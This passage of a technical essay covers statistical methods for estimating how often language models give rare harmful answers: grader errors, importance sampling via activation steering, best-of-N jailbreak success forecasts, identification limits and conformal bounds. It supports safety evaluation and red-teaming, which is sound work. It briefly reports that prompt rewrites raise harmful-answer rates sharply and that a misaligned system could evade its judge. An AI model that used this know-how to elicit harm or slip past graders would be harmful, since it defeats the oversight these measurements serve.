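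Having people review the flagged answers takes much less work. If they check all 1,010 and confirm ten, the exact 95% interval for the rate of harmful answers that the grader catches is 4.8 to 18.4 per million. The developer still has to account for the harmful answers that the grader missed. Suppose the grader catches 80 of 100 known harmful answers, which gives a 95% interval of 71% to 87% for s. Dividing the lower end of the first interval by 0.87 and the upper end by 0.71 gives a range of 5.5 to 26 per million for all harmful answers. This combined range has at least 90% coverage, because each interval can miss 5% of the time. It assumes that the 100 known harmful answers are as easy to recognise as those in the test.

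False positives can also make a tail forecast too low. Suppose a grader with f = 0.1% measures the ten highest probabilities in the running example, with enough answers per query that sampling noise is negligible. Their range shifts from 0.0025%–0.12% to 0.10%–0.22%. Every estimate is too high, but the scores are much closer together, so the fitted tail scale falls from 0.2 to 0.055. This lowers the forecast for Q(100,000) from 7% to 0.8%.

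This calculation assumes that the grader makes mistakes equally often on every query. If it makes more mistakes on some queries than others, those queries may fill the top ten, and the resulting error could be in either direction. Keyword graders are especially prone to this. Some of the keywords Jones and colleagues list are ordinary words, such as "red", "flow" and "reverse", which could easily appear in a harmless answer. Reading the flagged answers for the highest-scoring queries would catch many of these mistakes.

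Repeated sampling gives a grader more chances to make a mistake. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a test of five models on 313 harmful queries without jailbreaks. After 10,000 samples per query, a judge model had flagged at least one answer for 74% of queries to Llama-3.1-8B and 17.9% of queries to Olmo-3-7B. With that many samples, a judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer for 63% of queries even if every answer were harmless. The Olmo result suggests that the judge made fewer such errors on that model's answers, because a constant false-positive rate above about 1 in 50,000 would have led to flags on more than 17.9% of queries. The paper lists judge error as a limitation and says that a sufficiently strong misaligned system could evade detection.

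### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed to measure a small probability. The developer samples from a **proposal** model that shows the behaviour more often than the target model. The developer then weights each harmful answer by its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the proposal. Harmless answers count as zero, and the average over all k answers estimates the target model's elicitation probability.

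For example, suppose the true probability is 1 in 10,000 and the proposal makes every harmful answer 5,000 times more likely. Half of the proposal's answers will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000, so the average is about 1 in 10,000. With 500 answers, the standard error is about 4.5% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about five million answers for the same precision. Real proposals reduce the number of answers needed by much less because their weights vary from answer to answer.

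The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the weighted results divided by √k. This interval can be badly wrong if the proposal rarely produces some kinds of harmful answer. Suppose the target model gives one kind of harmful answer with probability 0.00001 and another with probability 0.00009. The proposal gives the first kind half the time and the second kind once in a million answers. In 99.95% of runs, a sample of 500 answers will include none of the second kind. The developer will then report about 0.00001, with an interval of roughly plus or minus 9% of that estimate, when the true value is 0.0001. In the remaining runs, a single answer of the second kind, with a weight of 90, raises the estimate to about 0.18.

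The average over all possible runs is still correct, so the estimator is unbiased, but almost every interval misses the true value. If the proposal can never produce the second kind of answer, even the average is wrong. A developer can check for this by comparing several proposals, though all of them may miss the same kind of answer.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* builds proposals with activation steering, which shifts the model's internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. To keep the proposal close to the target, the method can mix the steered model's token probabilities with the target's or switch to the target after the first few tokens. The settings come from a search on 10% of the queries. Mixing ensures the proposal can produce every answer the target can. If the target has a share α in the mixture, the ratio of target to proposal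 probability for each token is at most 1/α. But these ratios multiply over the whole answer, so a long answer can still have a huge weight.

The main test applied this method to the 313 queries and five models with 1 to about 14 billion parameters. Estimates from 1,000 proposal answers generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. A second test measured sycophancy and hallucination in two models, using 20 prompts for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. The paper reports that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

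The main comparison left out queries where ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, so it provides little evidence about probabilities far below 1 in 10,000, such as the estimate of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4. The comparison also used the same judge for both methods, so it could not detect the judge's errors.

Each estimate applies to one prompt, and small changes in wording can alter it greatly. The estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million for one query to Phi-4, but 19% for the most harmful of 25 rewrites. Picking the highest of 25 estimates can cause selection bias, so it was important to check with new samples. On 100 queries to Llama-3.1-8B, 100 ordinary samples produced a harmful answer for 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the rewrites with the highest estimates.

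### Intervals for one prompt

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, also estimated the probabilities of rare outputs for a fixed prompt, but they gave intervals for their estimates. They studied TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, and measured how often its 100-token continuations were very hard to read or had unusually low or high probability. Their sampler repeatedly cuts a continuation, generates a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours extreme values. They ran it at ten strengths of bias in each direction, then combined the samples and reweighted them to recover the original model's distribution.

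With roughly 400 million tokens per method, this approach reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling did. In the tails, its 96% intervals were also much narrower relative to the estimates. Dorman and colleagues calculated these intervals by resampling whole chains of linked samples, because samples within a chain are not independent. Judging by their step counts, they had about ten chains in each direction, which is few for a bootstrap.

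The intervals also leave out some of the error from running the chains for too short a time. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the chains, some tail estimates changed by nearly 100%, and the changes were often as large as half the width of the interval. They advise care in treating the intervals as having 96% coverage. Applying the method to harmful answers would also require a score that rises gradually towards harm, because a harmful-or-harmless label gives every harmless answer the same score and so cannot guide the sampler towards harmful ones.

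In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt. They treat all possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token, and search the branches that seem most likely to lead to harm. Whenever they reach a harmful answer, they add its exact probability to a running total. However poor the search is, the total cannot exceed the true probability if the grader is correct and an answer that has become harmful stays harmful as it continues.

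The table compares this bound with the exact binomial interval. Each used a budget of 1,000 tokens, and the model sampled at temperature 1.0 from its ten most likely next tokens.

| Model, one prompt each | Lower bound from tree search | Binomial 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0 to 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 to 5.2% |

The upper ends are high because 1,000 tokens cover few complete answers (about 12 for Phi-4). The tree search can prove that a harmful answer is possible, but it does not lower the upper end. In these two tests, the grader looked for any of three phrases, so the guarantee applies only to those phrases, not to harm in general. The results also depend on the sampling settings. At temperature 0.2, which makes likely tokens more likely, the lower bound for Llama fell to 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹. A developer should therefore measure elicitation probabilities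 with the settings the deployed model will use.

### Estimates for a population of prompts

The earlier paper *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) dealt with the risk over a population of prompts. Wu and Hilton drew random prompts from artificial distributions and had the model always choose its most likely next token. Each prompt therefore either produced the target token or did not, and the unknown quantity was the fraction that did.

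The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reports that its researchers tested models with one, two and four layers on eight prompt distributions. For each distribution, they chose 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens.

Wu and Hilton compared four methods. Two used importance sampling over prompts. One of these changed the probability of each prompt token separately, and the other searched for whole prompts that made the target token more likely. The remaining two methods fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and extrapolated into its tail. Importance sampling was more accurate, and searching for whole prompts worked better on the larger models. Because many raw estimates were zero,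 Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before comparing them, so the results do not show how accurate an unadjusted estimate would be.

Importance sampling fails if the developer cannot find any prompt that produces the behaviour. ARC gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that hash's probability. Extrapolating from activations can also give an estimate without a positive example, though the estimate's accuracy depends on the fitted distribution. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* studies the same single-token problem in trained models, with a sampler that works on activations.

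| Work | Risk studied | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Population of artificial prompts | Estimate |
| Dorman and colleagues | One prompt | Estimate with a 96% bootstrap interval |
| *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* | One prompt, with an extension to unseen prompts | Estimate |
| Nazeri and colleagues | One prompt | Guaranteed lower bound, with a binomial interval for comparison |

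Q(N) also depends on how elicitation probabilities vary across queries, so none of these results is an interval for it. A developer can combine the two kinds of uncertainty by simulation. Each run draws plausible values for the grader's error rates and every query's true probability, recalculates the scores, selects the highest ones again and refits the tail. It then draws one value of Q(N) from the sampling uncertainty around that fit. The middle 95% of these values across runs is the interval. Keeping the original ten queries fixed and calculating a separate interval for each would leave out the uncertainty about which queries belong in the tail.

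## Forecasts for repeated attempts and what the data can identify

The forecasts so far concern many different queries, each answered once. A repeated-attempt forecast concerns someone who makes the same request repeatedly. The quantity to forecast is the share of requests that succeed at least once in N attempts, where success means that the model shows the unwanted behaviour. Researchers call this share the attack success rate when they study jailbreaks and pass@k when they study maths or coding problems, with k as the number of attempts. The statistics are the same, so evidence from maths problems is relevant here. In this section, N counts attempts at one request, not queries in a deployment, and p is the probability that a single attempt at a given request succeeds.

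Forecasts for repeated attempts depend on the lowest elicitation probabilities, unlike worst-query forecasts, which depend on the highest. A request that succeeds half the time will almost certainly succeed within ten attempts, so the uncertainty for large N comes from requests that rarely succeed.

### How small probabilities produce a power law

If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the request fails N times in a row with probability (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN) when p is small. This probability falls exponentially with N for any single request, but the share of requests in a set that have never succeeded often falls much more slowly, roughly in proportion to N^(−b) for some constant b. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains this power law by the way p varies across requests.

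The share of requests with no success after N attempts is roughly the share with p below 1/N, because most requests with p well above 1/N have succeeded by then and most with p well below it have not. Suppose this share is proportional to the square root of 1/N, so that requests with p below 1 in 10,000 are a tenth as common as requests with p below 1 in 100. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 then leaves about a tenth as many requests without a success, which is a power law with b = 0.5.

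More precisely, if the density of p near zero is C × p^(b−1), the remaining share approaches C × Γ(b) × N^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers. Schaeffer and colleagues state this result for the negative log of the average success rate, which almost equals the remaining share once most requests have succeeded. They also prove the converse, that under mild conditions the density of p must have this form near zero if the average follows a power law.

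They checked the explanation on 128 maths problems and on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection. The failure rate for each request fell exponentially, as expected. The average rate followed a power law for most models but fell faster for Llama 3 8B, which gave a harmful answer to every request within the sampling budget and so had no group of very resistant requests.

A power law cannot continue forever on a fixed list of requests. Eventually only the request with the smallest non-zero p contributes to the decline, which becomes exponential again. If some requests have p = 0, the success rate levels off below 100%.

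### The Beta model

A common choice for the spread of p is the **Beta distribution**, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). Its mean is α/(α + β). Near zero the second factor is almost 1, so α is the power-law exponent b. The share of requests that succeed within N attempts is then approximately

1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α) for large N.

With β = 10 and N = 1,000 attempts, the formula gives a success rate of about 75% for α = 0.3 and about 90% for α = 0.5, compared with 2.9% and 4.8% for a single attempt. When α is smaller, more requests have a tiny probability of success, so risk grows more slowly with N. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive this formula in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, but at one point they reverse the effect of α, writing that risk grows rapidly when α is small.

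To estimate α and β, a developer makes n attempts at each of m requests and counts the successes. Under the Beta model, each count follows a beta-binomial distribution, and the developer chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. This model is hierarchical, like those in the previous section, so it can handle requests with no successes.

The plain Beta model implies that every request eventually succeeds. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fraction π of requests never succeeds, so the success rate approaches 1 − π as attempts increase. But it is hard to tell from the counts whether a request has p = 0 or a very small p.

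### From uncertain parameters to an interval

Suppose a developer makes 100 attempts at each of 159 requests and estimates α = 0.3 and β = 10. Feng and colleagues' large-sample formula gives standard errors of about 0.046 for α and 2.1 for β. Two methods turn these standard errors into an interval for the success rate after 1,000 attempts.

The first is the delta method, applied to the log of the remaining share. It uses the errors in both parameters and their correlation, which is about 0.7 here. Because the correlation is positive, the two errors partly cancel, since a larger α raises the forecast and a larger β lowers it.

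The second method starts from the success rate already observed after n attempts, A, and uses only α to extend it:

forecast = 1 − (1 − A) × (n/N)^α.

Feng and colleagues call this the anchored estimator. They calculate the forecast at each end of the confidence interval for α, which runs from 0.21 to 0.39 in the example. If the observed A is 52%, as the fitted Beta distribution implies, the results are as follows.

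| Method | Forecast for 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Delta method, α and β uncertain | 75% | 65% to 82% |
| Anchored, only α uncertain | 76% | 70% to 80% |

The anchored interval is narrower because it treats A as exact. With 159 requests drawn from a larger population, A has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and an unrepresentative sample of requests would tend to shift A and α in the same direction. The anchored interval is therefore too narrow for a claim about the population, though it is more defensible for a claim about only those 159 requests.

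Uncertainty in α has a far larger effect on the reverse estimate, the number of attempts needed to bring the success rate to 95%. The anchored formula gives about 190,000 attempts in the example, but the ends of the interval for α give 34,000 and 4.7 million.

### Accuracy on real attempts

Feng and colleagues tested their forecasts on the same 159 HarmBench requests, using three automated ways of generating attempts, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and two graders. Each attempt drew a new prompt, a new answer and a new judgement, so p describes the whole procedure, not just the model. They made 10,000 attempts at each request to establish the true success rates, then used a random 100 of those attempts to forecast the rate after 1,000.

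Across the twelve combinations, the anchored forecasts had a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points and a largest error of 6 points. A baseline that treated each request's observed success rate as its true p had a much larger mean absolute error, 12.04 points, because it assigned zero probability of future success to requests with no successes in 100 attempts.

The average error makes the forecasts look somewhat better than they are. In six of the twelve combinations, more than 97% of requests eventually succeeded, so errors measured in percentage points tend to be small. In one of these, 0.03% of requests had still not succeeded after 1,000 attempts, while the forecast was 0.29%. Nine of the twelve forecasts of the success rate were too low, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts tend to be underestimates.

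With 200 attempts per request instead of 50, the average error fell from 2.3 points to 1.3. Using only 80 of the 159 requests raised it from 1.7 to 2.1, and using 40 raised it to 2.9. The forecasts for 1,000 attempts extrapolated from the data by a factor of at most 20. The reported errors are for point forecasts, so they do not show how often the intervals would have contained the true rate.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether the Beta distribution fitted the counts. Nine combinations passed, one was marginal and two failed. In the poor fits, too many requests had observed success rates near 0 or 1. As with tests of tail shape, a pass is weak evidence for the forecast, because the requests that matter most at large N usually have no successes in 100 attempts.

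Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fit the same beta-binomial model but divide the attempts unevenly among requests. Each new attempt goes to a request with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the one with the fewest attempts. Easy requests therefore receive few attempts. They tested this on existing datasets, each with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 maths problems, programming problems or harmful requests. Their main comparison uses 10,000 attempts in total from each dataset, about 1% of its data.

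Kazdan and colleagues compared their method with two others. One, from Schaeffer and colleagues, sorts the observed success rates into bins and fits a Beta distribution to the bins. They found that it put too much weight near zero and consistently underestimated success when the number of attempts, N, was large. The other fits a straight line to the success rates measured at small N and extends it. They object that the errors in these measurements are correlated, because the measurements all come from the same data, and have unequal variances. The line can also follow a trend that doesn't hold at large N. For example, if the remaining share is 0.5/N + 0.01/N^0.1, the first term is about six times as large as the second at N = 10, but only a tenth as large at N = 1,000.

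The line fit did very badly, with some forecasts above 100%. Part of the error may come from the formula rather than the data. The formula Kazdan and colleagues print fits a line to the negative log of the success rate against log N, which permits rates above 100%. The power law that Schaeffer and colleagues describe fits a line to the log of that negative log, so its forecasts cannot exceed 100%. If the experiments used the printed formula, they provide little evidence about the usual power-law fit.

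In a simulation with 64 requests and 256 attempts in total, Kazdan and colleagues forecast the success rate after 1,000 attempts.

| Fitting method | Typical error, attempts spread evenly | Typical error, attempts focused on hard requests |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| Binned Beta | 17 points | 5 points |

The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error. The simulation drew p from a uniform distribution, which is the Beta distribution with α = β = 1, so it favours the beta-binomial fit. On real data, the beta-binomial method was usually the most accurate of the three. For some models, its squared error was less than a tenth of that of the other methods.

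Kazdan and colleagues plot bootstrap ranges that contain the middle 95% of their estimates. These ranges show how much a forecast varies when the sampled attempts change, but they do not include the error from choosing a Beta distribution. Kazdan and colleagues point out that even with unlimited attempts, their forecast approaches that of the best-fitting Beta distribution, which may differ from the true success rate.

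### What n attempts per request can identify

Singh and Singh (2026) raise a more basic objection in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. They ask what a developer could learn from n attempts per request if unlimited requests removed ordinary sampling error. The data would determine the success rate for N attempts when N is at most n, but usually only a range for that rate when N is larger.

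The simplest case is n = 1. Suppose a developer tries each request once and 1% of attempts succeed. The mean of p is then 1%, but the data contain nothing about how p varies between requests. Two extreme populations fit equally well:

- If 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the success rate after 100 attempts is still 1%.
- If every request has p = 1%, the success rate after 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

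Mixtures of the two populations can produce any value in between. When the mean of p is 1%, the average chance of success within 100 attempts cannot exceed 63%. If p rises for a request that already succeeds often and falls by the same amount for one that succeeds less often, the first request's chance of success within 100 attempts rises by less than the second's falls. Testing a million requests once each would measure the 1% very precisely but leave the range from 1% to 63% unchanged.

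A second attempt at each request also gives the share of requests that succeed both times, which is the average of p², the **second moment** of the distribution. If this share is 5 in 10,000, the range for 100 attempts narrows to between 20% and 62%. At the low end, a fifth of requests have p = 5% and the rest never succeed. At the high end, about 4 in 10,000 always succeed and the rest have p = 0.96%. Both populations would produce the same proportions of requests with zero, one and two successes.

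In general, if attempts are independent, the probability of any particular number of successes in n attempts is an average of a polynomial in p of degree n. The counts therefore determine the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n, and nothing else about the distribution. The share that fails N times in a row is the average of (1 − p)^N, which involves powers up to p^N. When N is larger than n, the counts don't determine the averages of the higher powers, and adding more requests only improves the precision of the first n averages. The counts don't determine the exponent α either. Singh and Singh construct two smooth distributions with different power-law exponents that give identical counts for a chosen n.

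Two attempts per request are sometimes enough to determine the success rate after 100 attempts. If only 1 request in 10,000 had succeeded both times in the example, the average of p² would equal the square of the average of p. Every request would then have p = 1%, and the success rate after 100 attempts would be 63%.

This kind of range is called an **identified set**, and the situation is called **partial identification**. A confidence interval shrinks as the developer tests more requests, but an identified set shrinks only with more attempts per request or further assumptions. In the two-attempt example, fitting a Beta distribution to the same two averages gives a forecast of 33%. With enough requests, the confidence interval around that forecast could narrow to 32.9% to 33.1%, but only because the fit assumes that p follows a Beta distribution. Without that assumption, forecasts of 20%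 and 62% would fit the data just as well.

Without that assumption, a valid interval must account for both the identified set and sampling error. Singh and Singh give a simple one based on the share of requests with no successes. If 1,000 requests with one attempt each produce ten successes, the exact 95% interval for the mean of p is 0.48% to 1.83%. Their formula then gives a 95% interval of 0.48% to 84% (1 − 0.9817^100) for the success rate after 100 attempts. The lower limit allows for the case where the same requests always succeed.

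### How wide the range is in practice

Singh and Singh calculated identified sets from public records of 10,000 attempts at each of 127 to 140 maths or programming problems. They treated each problem's observed success rate as its true p. They then worked out what one could learn about the results after 1,000 attempts from an evaluation with 16 or 64 attempts per problem and unlimited problems of the same kinds. The figures are the shares of problems still unsolved by then.

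| Problems and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths), Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 17% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K (school maths), Llama 3 70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests (programming), Llama 3 70B | 71% | 50% to 78% | 71% |

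With 16 attempts, the ends of the range differ by a factor of 1.5 for CodeContests and by more than 2,600 for the larger model on MATH. With 64, the ends of each range nearly coincide. The objection is therefore much weaker when a developer can make many attempts per request, but only if the proportions of requests with each number of successes are known almost exactly. Ordinary 16-digit arithmetic was not precise enough to calculate any of the 64-attempt ranges, and the sampling error from about a hundred requests is far larger than an error in the sixteenth digit. For a real sample the size of the first MATH set, with 16 attempts each, Singh and Singh's simple 95% interval for the unsolved share typically runs from almost zero to 42%. That interval uses only the requests with no successes, so a method that used all the counts could narrow it.

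The theorem treats requests as random draws from a population and uses only the pooled counts. On a fixed list, each request has its own p, which the attempts on that request can in principle identify. In practice, n attempts leave the noise described in the previous section, so using each request's own attempts does not help much with requests that have no successes.

Singh and Singh also fitted the Beta model to the results expected from 64 attempts, this time using slightly smoothed success rates so that no problem had p = 0. The forecast for the unsolved share was too high in three of the four cases. For the smaller model on MATH, for example, it was 8.7% against about 6.6%. For GSM8K the forecast was 0.001%, far below the 95% interval of 0.09% to 0.38%. One GSM8K problem had a success rate of 13 in 10,000, while every other problem had a rate above 20%. The Beta distribution fitted the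 many easy problems and gave almost no probability to a success rate as low as the hard problem's.

In a jailbreak test, the first kind of error would understate the risk and the second would overstate it. Singh and Singh chose the four cases for contrast, so these results don't show that Beta forecasts generally fail in one direction.

### The case for stating an assumption and using it

Singh and Singh allow parametric forecasts, which assume a family of distributions such as the Beta. They argue that a developer should justify such a forecast by its accuracy on held-out attempts, rather than by claiming to have recovered the distribution near zero from the counts. They recommend reporting direct estimates for N up to n and, for larger N, a range or confidence region that does not assume a family of distributions. They also recommend presenting the parametric forecast as a result that depends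 on its model.

By that standard, the small errors that Feng and colleagues report are useful evidence. The range without assumptions treats very unlikely populations the same as plausible ones, and the Beta forecasts were usually within a few points of the truth. But that evidence covers only forecasts of up to 1,000 attempts on one collection of requests. It does not show that the same curve holds for a million attempts, where the result would depend on requests that no test of this size could measure.

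The choice of assumption also affects how a developer should divide a fixed number of attempts among requests. For a Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4 and 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues found that the standard error of α was smallest with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. That design is efficient if the Beta model is right, but it determines only ten moments of the distribution and barely tests the Beta model near zero. A developer could add 1,000 attempts at each of 50 randomly chosen requests and compare the observed success rate with the forecast. If the true rate were 75%, the observed rate would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so this check would usually expose a forecast that was 20 points too low but not one that was 5 points too low.

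## Testing whether intervals contain the outcome as often as claimed

Comparing one forecast with held-out results can expose a bad forecast, but it can't show whether a method's 95% intervals contain the outcome 95% of the time. Coverage is a rate over many forecasts, so a developer has to calculate many intervals and compare each with data that played no part in it. This is called a **backtest**. For worst-query risk, it could work as follows:

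1. Fix every detail of the method in advance, including how many scores the fit uses.
2. Measure the elicitation probabilities of a large pool of queries for one behaviour and one model.
3. Draw a small evaluation set from the pool and calculate a 95% prediction interval for the worst query in a much larger deployment.
4. Draw the deployment set from the remaining queries and record whether its highest score falls inside, above or below the interval.
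5. Repeat for other behaviours and models.

Jones and colleagues' misuse tests already have this structure, with about 100,000 scored queries for each of 19 substances. A developer with their data could add intervals without scoring more queries.

The outcome in step 4 has to match the kind of interval. Suppose a developer tests a confidence interval for Q(100,000) against the highest of 100,000 scores. In the running example, with ten exceedances and an exponential tail, the interval would contain that score about 92% of the time. With a hundred exceedances, the figure would fall to about 70%, because more data narrows the confidence interval but does not reduce how much the highest score varies. Both intervals are correct for Q(100,000). Testing them properly would take far more than 100,000 queries, since on average only one query in 100,000 scores above Q(100,000).

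### Counting the tests

In 100 independent tests of a method whose intervals have 95% coverage, the observed coverage has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05/100), or about 2.2 percentage points. If five of the 100 intervals miss, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true coverage runs from 89% to 98%. A developer who rejects the method after ten or more misses would reject one with only 90% coverage about 55% of the time. Higher coverage takes more tests to check, and showing with 95% confidence that it is at least 99.9% takes about 3,000 independent tests without a miss.

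The 1,000 evaluation sets that Jones and colleagues drew for each substance are not independent tests, because they all came from the same query pool. If the tail for one substance bends beyond the range the evaluation sets cover, nearly all 1,000 of its intervals could miss the outcome. Suppose a method succeeds on every evaluation set for 18 substances and fails on every set for the nineteenth. Its observed coverage is 94.7%, and treating the 19,000 results as independent gives a standard error of 0.16 percentage points, which makes the method look well confirmed. But the method has failed on one behaviour out of 19, and the exact 95% interval for its coverage on new behaviours runs from 74% to 99.9%. Even with no failures on 19 behaviours, the developer could conclude only that coverage is at least 85%.

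Even the 19 behaviours may not be fully independent, because one model wrote all the queries from similar instructions. Using four target models does not produce 76 independent tests, because all four received the same queries and two are the base versions of the other two. A developer can partly address this by reporting coverage for each behaviour and resampling whole behaviours to calculate the uncertainty in that coverage. The splits are still useful for checking how well an interval handles sampling noise.

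Misses above the interval need their own count, since they are the cases where the worst query was more dangerous than the interval allowed. A 95% interval with equal error on each side should miss above 2.5% of the time. If five outcomes in 100 fall above and none below, the overall coverage is exactly 95%, but the upper end has failed twice as often as it should. (Even a correct interval would have five or more misses above in about 11% of such backtests.)

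### Scores that penalise misses and width

An interval from 0 to 100% always contains the true probability, so a backtest that measures only coverage would rank it above every useful method. The **interval score** avoids this by adding a penalty for misses to the interval's width. For an interval from l to u with stated coverage 1 − α, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval).

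The last distance is zero if the interval contains the outcome, and lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, 2/α is 40, so missing the outcome by 0.1 raises the score as much as widening the interval by 4.

The next table applies this to three intervals for the worst of 100,000 queries in the running example. Widths and distances are on the elicitation-score scale.

| Interval | Width | Interval score if the worst query has p = 37% | Interval score if the worst query has p = 72% |
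|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval for Q(100,000), 0.9% to 55% | 2.07 | 2.07 | 25.3 |
| Prediction interval, 0.9% to 68% | 2.52 | 2.52 | 8.1 |
| One in a billion to 99% | 7.63 | 7.63 | 7.63 |

A single outcome can give the wrong interval the better score, as both outcomes do here, so the developer has to average the interval score over many tests. Dependent splits cause the same problem for this average as they do for coverage.

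A developer who needs only an upper bound can use the **quantile score**, where lower is better. For a bound q meant to hold with probability τ, the score is τ × (y − q) if the outcome y is above q and (1 − τ) × (q − y) otherwise. At τ = 0.95, the penalty for a bound that is too low is 19 times the penalty for one that is too high by the same amount. Raising q slightly increases the score by 1 − τ per unit when the outcome is below q and reduces it by τ per unit when the outcome is above q. These effects balance on average when the outcome exceeds q with probability 1 − τ, so a forecaster cannot improve the expected score by reporting anything other than the true quantile.

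Both measures depend on the scale used for the probabilities. If most worst-query probabilities are tiny, a bound that is too low by a factor of 1,000 incurs almost no penalty on the plain probability scale. The developer should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results.

### Calibrating from past errors

Developers can also use past forecast errors to set the width of new intervals. **Conformal prediction** does this without assuming a particular distribution for the errors. Suppose a developer has forecast the worst-query risk for 19 past behaviours and measured each outcome. The error for each behaviour is the highest deployment score minus the forecast. The developer gets an upper bound for a new behaviour by adding the largest of the 19 errors to its forecast.

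The bound assumes that the twenty behaviours are **exchangeable**, meaning that their order carries no information about their errors. The new behaviour then has the same 1 in 20 chance as any other of having the largest error, so the bound holds with probability 19/20, or 95%. If the largest past error was 0.9 and the new forecast is a score of −0.98 (7%), the upper bound is a score of −0.08 (34%).

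A finite bound computed from 19 behaviours can guarantee at most 95% coverage. A 99% bound would need the twentieth-smallest error, but there are only 19. Conformal methods set the missing error to infinity by convention, so the bound on the probability becomes 100%. A finite 99% bound requires at least 99 past behaviours, and a 99.9% bound requires 999. Splitting the 19 pools into 19,000 evaluations does not help, because errors from the same behaviour resemble each other more than they resemble the error for a new one, so the developer should use one error per behaviour.

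The 95% is also an average over possible sets of past behaviours. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) gives the distribution of coverage across such sets. For 19 independent behaviours and a 95% bound, this distribution implies that about 14% of sets produce a bound with less than 90% coverage, and 5% produce one with less than about 85%. The guarantee doesn't apply separately to each kind of behaviour. A bound could hold for every chemical topic, fail for most cyberattacks, and still average 95% coverage overall.

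Unlike the intervals in earlier sections, conformal prediction uses past errors, which include the effects of a bent tail or a missing failure type if past behaviours had them. It also produces a range, unlike the linear correction that Schwarzer and Niekum fitted to their forecasts. But exchangeability is a strong assumption for language models. Developers may have past results mostly for familiar behaviours and need forecasts for unfamiliar ones, and a new model may have had different safety training. A forecast for a billion queries is also not exchangeable with past forecasts for 100,000 queries based on evaluations of 1,000, because the errors in those forecasts measure how wrong a hundredfold extrapolation tends to be.

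### Extreme conformal prediction

Pasche and colleagues extend conformal prediction to confidence levels that would normally require more past errors than are available. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest errors and extrapolate to a higher quantile. Because this estimate can be too low, they use the upper end of a confidence interval for the quantile instead. For 99.9% coverage, they can take a 99.95% confidence interval for the 99.95% quantile. The new error falls below the resulting bound whenever the interval contains the quantile and the error is below the quantile. If the confidence interval has its stated coverage, this happens with probability at least 0.9995 × 0.9995, or 99.9%.

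In their simulations, Pasche and colleagues used 1,000 to 10,000 past observations to construct bounds at levels from 99.9% to 99.999%, with 100 repetitions of each setting. They fitted the tail to the top 5% of errors, or 50 errors in the smallest samples. In most settings, ordinary conformal prediction gave infinite bounds. The results for the other methods depended on how they handled uncertainty in the extrapolated quantile:

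- Using the estimated quantile alone gave too little coverage with small samples and high confidence levels.
- Profile-likelihood intervals met the target in every setting with heavy-tailed noise when the underlying predictions were exact. With predictions from a neural network, coverage fell slightly short in one setting, at 99.999%.
- Bootstrap and delta-method intervals were less cautious and fell slightly short at the highest levels.

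The profile-likelihood calculation had numerical problems in up to 85% of repetitions with 1,000 observations at the highest level, but in none with 10,000. Pasche and colleagues recommend using the bootstrap when small changes to the settings don't fix the problem. With normally distributed noise, all three kinds of interval had higher coverage than claimed.

They also forecast the next day's flow of the Aare river in Bern. They trained several models on data from 1939 to 1951, calibrated the bounds on the following ten years and tested them on the next 38. To allow for the seasons, they gave more weight to past errors from the same time of year. The extreme conformal bounds met the target for every model at every level tested, up to 99.99%, while ordinary conformal bounds were infinite at the two highest levels.

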